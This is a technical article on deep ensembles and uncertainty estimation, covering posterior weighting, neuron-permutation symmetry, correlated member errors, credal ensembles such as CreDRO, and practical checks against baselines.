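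The other way is to leave the members in place and give them unequal weights. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) notes that the usual equal weights amount to assuming that all members have the same posterior probability. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) avoids this assumption when fitting scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training data. It groups solutions with similar predictions, keeps one from each group, and weights it by an estimate of its posterior probability. For a Gaussian peak in d dimensions, the standard estimate is

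log weight = log density at the peak + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

where H contains the second derivatives of the negative log density. The last two terms give the logarithm of the volume.

Weighting each network by the height and volume of its posterior peak works for a formula with a few parameters, but in a large network the weights are very sensitive to small differences in either. If two networks' average training losses differ by 0.0005 over 50,000 images, their log densities differ by 25, and the one with the lower loss gets about 70 billion times the weight before volume is considered. Errors in the volume can have an even larger effect. In a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, overestimating the widths of one peak by an average of 0.01% would multiply its weight by about 10^478. Equal weights are not correct, but they keep more than one hypothesis in the average.

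Rügamer points out that in the case described earlier, with unlimited data and no spare neurons, the ensemble and the posterior have the same limiting form because both consist of equally likely reordered copies of one solution. This match requires every training run to find the best solution, which networks with few spare neurons often fail to do. Even when the two match, we learn little about how well disagreement measures uncertainty, because all the copies make the same prediction and the correct epistemic uncertainty is zero.

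### A comparison with 1,000 trained networks

The distinction between training frequency and posterior probability affects how to interpret an apparently strong result for deep ensembles. In a 2023 preprint, Laurent and colleagues measured the distance between the weights from several approximate Bayesian methods and an estimate of the posterior. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of draws from different samples with that of draws from the same sample, and is zero when the two distributions match. The deep ensemble's distance was 0.0 on all three image datasets.

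The estimate of the posterior was a set of 1,000 independently trained networks. The deep ensemble consisted of other networks trained the same way, so its distance from that estimate had to be close to zero, and Laurent and colleagues describe its perfect score as expected. In case 1 above, an ensemble split equally between A and B would score better on this test than a perfect sampler that drew A 90% of the time.

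The design also favours methods that leave most of a trained network unchanged. For the ResNet-18s, the Laplace approximation was applied to ten trained networks and varied only their last layers. It had the second-smallest distance, after the deep ensemble, on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. But its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 34.4%, compared with 65.4% for the deep ensemble, so a small distance between weights does not guarantee good predictions.

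The disagreement measurements are more informative because they do not depend on the reference networks. The table shows results for four of the methods on CIFAR-100, with mutual information in nats. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve for distinguishing SVHN's images of house numbers from CIFAR-100 images.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information, CIFAR-100 | Mutual information, SVHN | Detection of SVHN (%) |
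|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, one network | 70.7 | 0.313 | 0.706 | 84.5 |
| Laplace, ten networks | 75.2 | 0.505 | 1.283 | 95.1 |
| SWAG, ten networks | 68.4 | 0.075 | 0.330 | 97.9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 75.9 | 0.265 | 0.901 | 97.1 |

The Laplace approximation around a single network produced more disagreement on CIFAR-100 than ten separately trained networks, and SWAG had the lowest value in the table even though it started from ten separate networks. The level of disagreement therefore does not prove whether an ensemble has visited one mode or several.

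Samples from a Gaussian around a single trained network can disagree by almost any amount, depending on the width chosen for the Gaussian. Suppose the network's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the only other class by 2. With a narrow Gaussian, two samples might shift this difference to 1.5 and 2.5, which gives a mutual information of 0.013 nats. With a wider one, they might shift it to −1 and 5, which gives 0.347 nats.

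In an extreme case on Tiny ImageNet, the single-network Laplace approximation had a mutual information of 2.12 nats, compared with 0.45 nats for the deep ensemble, and its accuracy was 29.7%. Disagreement this large mainly indicates that the approximation damaged the network.

Disagreement is useful only if it is larger where the training data constrain the model's predictions less. Mutual information was 3.4 times as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-100 for the deep ensemble, 4.4 times for SWAG and 2.3 times for the single-network Laplace approximation. In the table, a higher ratio generally goes with better detection, but SWAG around one network had a ratio of 5.4 and a detection score of only 30.7%.

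### Why spread among weights is a poor measure

Because symmetry copies can be far apart, the variance of an ensemble's weights can be large when its predictions are identical. Consider the two-neuron ReLU network from the opening section, with neurons (1, 0, 2) and (3, −3, −1), and suppose it is equally likely to appear in either order. Each neuron position then has a mean of (2, −1.5, 0.5). The variances of the six weights add up to

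2 × (1² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 11

The variance of the prediction is zero at every input. D'Angelo and Fortuin warn that such copies give "a false sense of diversity".

Rügamer argues for counting uncertainty about weights as epistemic. The usual measures, such as mutual information and the variance of predictions, are unaffected by changes in the weights that leave the function the same. Rügamer adds the sum of the weights' variances to cover everything about the network that the data leave undetermined. In simulations with the correct number of neurons, the variance of the predictions vanished as the dataset grew, while the variance of the weights stayed constant. Within a single ordering of the neurons, the weight variance also vanished, so the remaining variance came from reordering them.

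The argument is strongest for methods that use the weights directly. In continual learning, a network learns several tasks in turn, and some methods protect earlier knowledge by estimating which weights are important and limiting changes to them. Rügamer found that variance from redundant neurons distorted these estimates and restricted updates too much. Correcting for it helped the network adapt. A similar correction improved checks of whether a sampler had converged. Interpretability and model compression can also depend on individual weights.

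Counting variance that comes from the order of the neurons would be misleading for predictions. Many definitions describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce, but no amount of data can determine the order of the neurons. Sorting the neurons removes this variance without revealing anything about the task. Rügamer agrees that working with functions largely avoids the problem. The dispute is partly about terminology, and Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention. A user who wants to know whether to trust a prediction needs the variance of the predictions.

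### Agreement on a shared error

Measuring predictions instead of weights does not reveal an error that all members make. Suppose each of M members has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and any two members' errors have a correlation of r. The expected variance between members, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator, and the expected squared error of their average are

disagreement = (1 − r)σ²

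squared error of the ensemble = σ²[r + (1 − r)/M]

For five members with σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Squared error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

As the members' errors become more alike, the ensemble gets worse but appears more certain. Graph networks that predicted road traffic showed this false certainty. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, warn of the same problem in networks that replace engineering simulations, such as those of airflow around a car.

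Rescaling on validation data can correct uncertainty estimates that are too large or too small. On a dataset of car shapes, this brought the coverage of the prediction intervals close to the intended level for familiar shapes. But rescaling can't separate a correct prediction from a wrong one if the ensemble members agree equally well on both, because it multiplies both uncertainty estimates by the same factor. A factor fitted to familiar data may also be wrong for unfamiliar data.

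### Credal ensembles

Credal methods represent uncertainty by a set of possible probability distributions instead of one average. The simplest version takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class and allows every distribution within those limits. The uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the probability of the first class ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. The entropy ranges from 0.325 to 0.673 nats, and the credal uncertainty is the width of that range, 0.348 nats. The mutual information of the same pair is only 0.063 nats. Two symmetry copies make the same predictions, so both measures are zero.

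This approach partly avoids the problem of proportions. In the example with modes A and B, the range is 0.1 to 0.9 and the credal uncertainty is 0.368 whenever at least one member reaches each mode. However, a hypothesis with very little posterior probability counts as much as a likely one, so a single poor member can inflate the estimate. The range is also still narrow when members share an error.

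Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that disagreement between random starts mainly reflects the randomness of training. The finding that one changed bit produces nearly as much disagreement as a new random start supports them. In their method, CreDRO, the members also differ in how much they concentrate on difficult examples. Member i trains only on the fraction δᵢ of each batch with the highest loss, where

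δᵢ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (i − 1)/(M − 1)

With five members, the fractions are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. The idea is that difficult examples may come from groups that are rare in training but more common in later use, so using different fractions trains each member for a different degree of change in the data.

Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and used the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty to detect images from other datasets. The scores are areas under the ROC curve in percent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

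| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | CreDRO |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.8 | 97.4 |
| Places365 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.9 | 91.1 |

The measure and the training each contribute to the improvement. For CIFAR-100 images, applying the credal measure to an ordinary ensemble raised the score from 90.6 to 91.6. The new training method with ordinary mutual information also reached 91.6, and the combination reached 92.5. A user can therefore get about half of the combined gain without retraining. CreDRO's averaged predictions were also more accurate on CIFAR-10 (96.37% against 95.69%), so better members may account for part of the rest.

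Difficult examples may be mislabelled, in which case concentrating on them would be harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this by corrupting 10% and 20% of the training labels. CreDRO still detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ensembles and better than a version that selected its training examples at random.

Using a credal set does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates. Wang and colleagues trained models on tissue images from three medical centres and tested them on images from two others that used different scanners. They then removed the images with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. CreDRO did best, but with an earlier credal method, accuracy fell as they removed more images, so its uncertainty estimates were worse than random selection for deciding which images to send to a doctor.

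### Checking an ensemble

A practitioner can begin by comparing the members' predictions on held-out data rather than the distance between their weights. Class probabilities are better to compare than labels, and it helps to look at individual inputs as well as the average, because the average can hide strong disagreement on a few inputs.

An ensemble made of two copies of one trained network should have a mutual information of zero, and reordering the neurons in one copy should change this only by rounding error. A clearly positive value suggests a fault in the measurement, such as random augmentation or dropout that is still active during testing. The reordered copy also shows how far apart the weights of two networks can be when they compute the same function.

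The next step is to measure disagreement on data that differ from the training set in ways likely to occur in use, such as images from another hospital or a new type of car. Disagreement on familiar data can't replace this measurement, because it was uncorrelated with disagreement on shifted data among 1,000 ResNet-18s. Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing on both familiar and deliberately shifted data before using uncertainty to decide which predictions need review.

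Where the correct answers are available, one can repeat the rejection test from the tissue images. If A(r) is the accuracy after removing the fraction r of inputs with the highest uncertainty, the share of the possible improvement is

(A(r) − A(0))/(1 − A(0))

An increase from 80% to 90% gives 0.5. A value near zero means that the uncertainty does not identify the errors, and a negative value means that filtering by uncertainty disproportionately removes correct predictions. The measure can reveal when members agree on a wrong prediction, which no comparison between the members can do.

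Finally, the ensemble's predictions need to be scored against suitable baselines. The average member is too easy a baseline because, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* explains, an ensemble's loss can never exceed the average loss of its members under standard measures such as cross-entropy. A single network chosen on validation data is a fairer baseline, ideally one that uses as much computation as the whole ensemble.

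A constant prediction is also a necessary baseline. In classification it gives every input the class frequencies of the training set, and in regression it gives the mean and variance of the training targets. An ensemble can have a much lower loss than its members' average without beating this baseline. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. Their average loss is 1.204. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, the same as predicting 50% for both classes every time.
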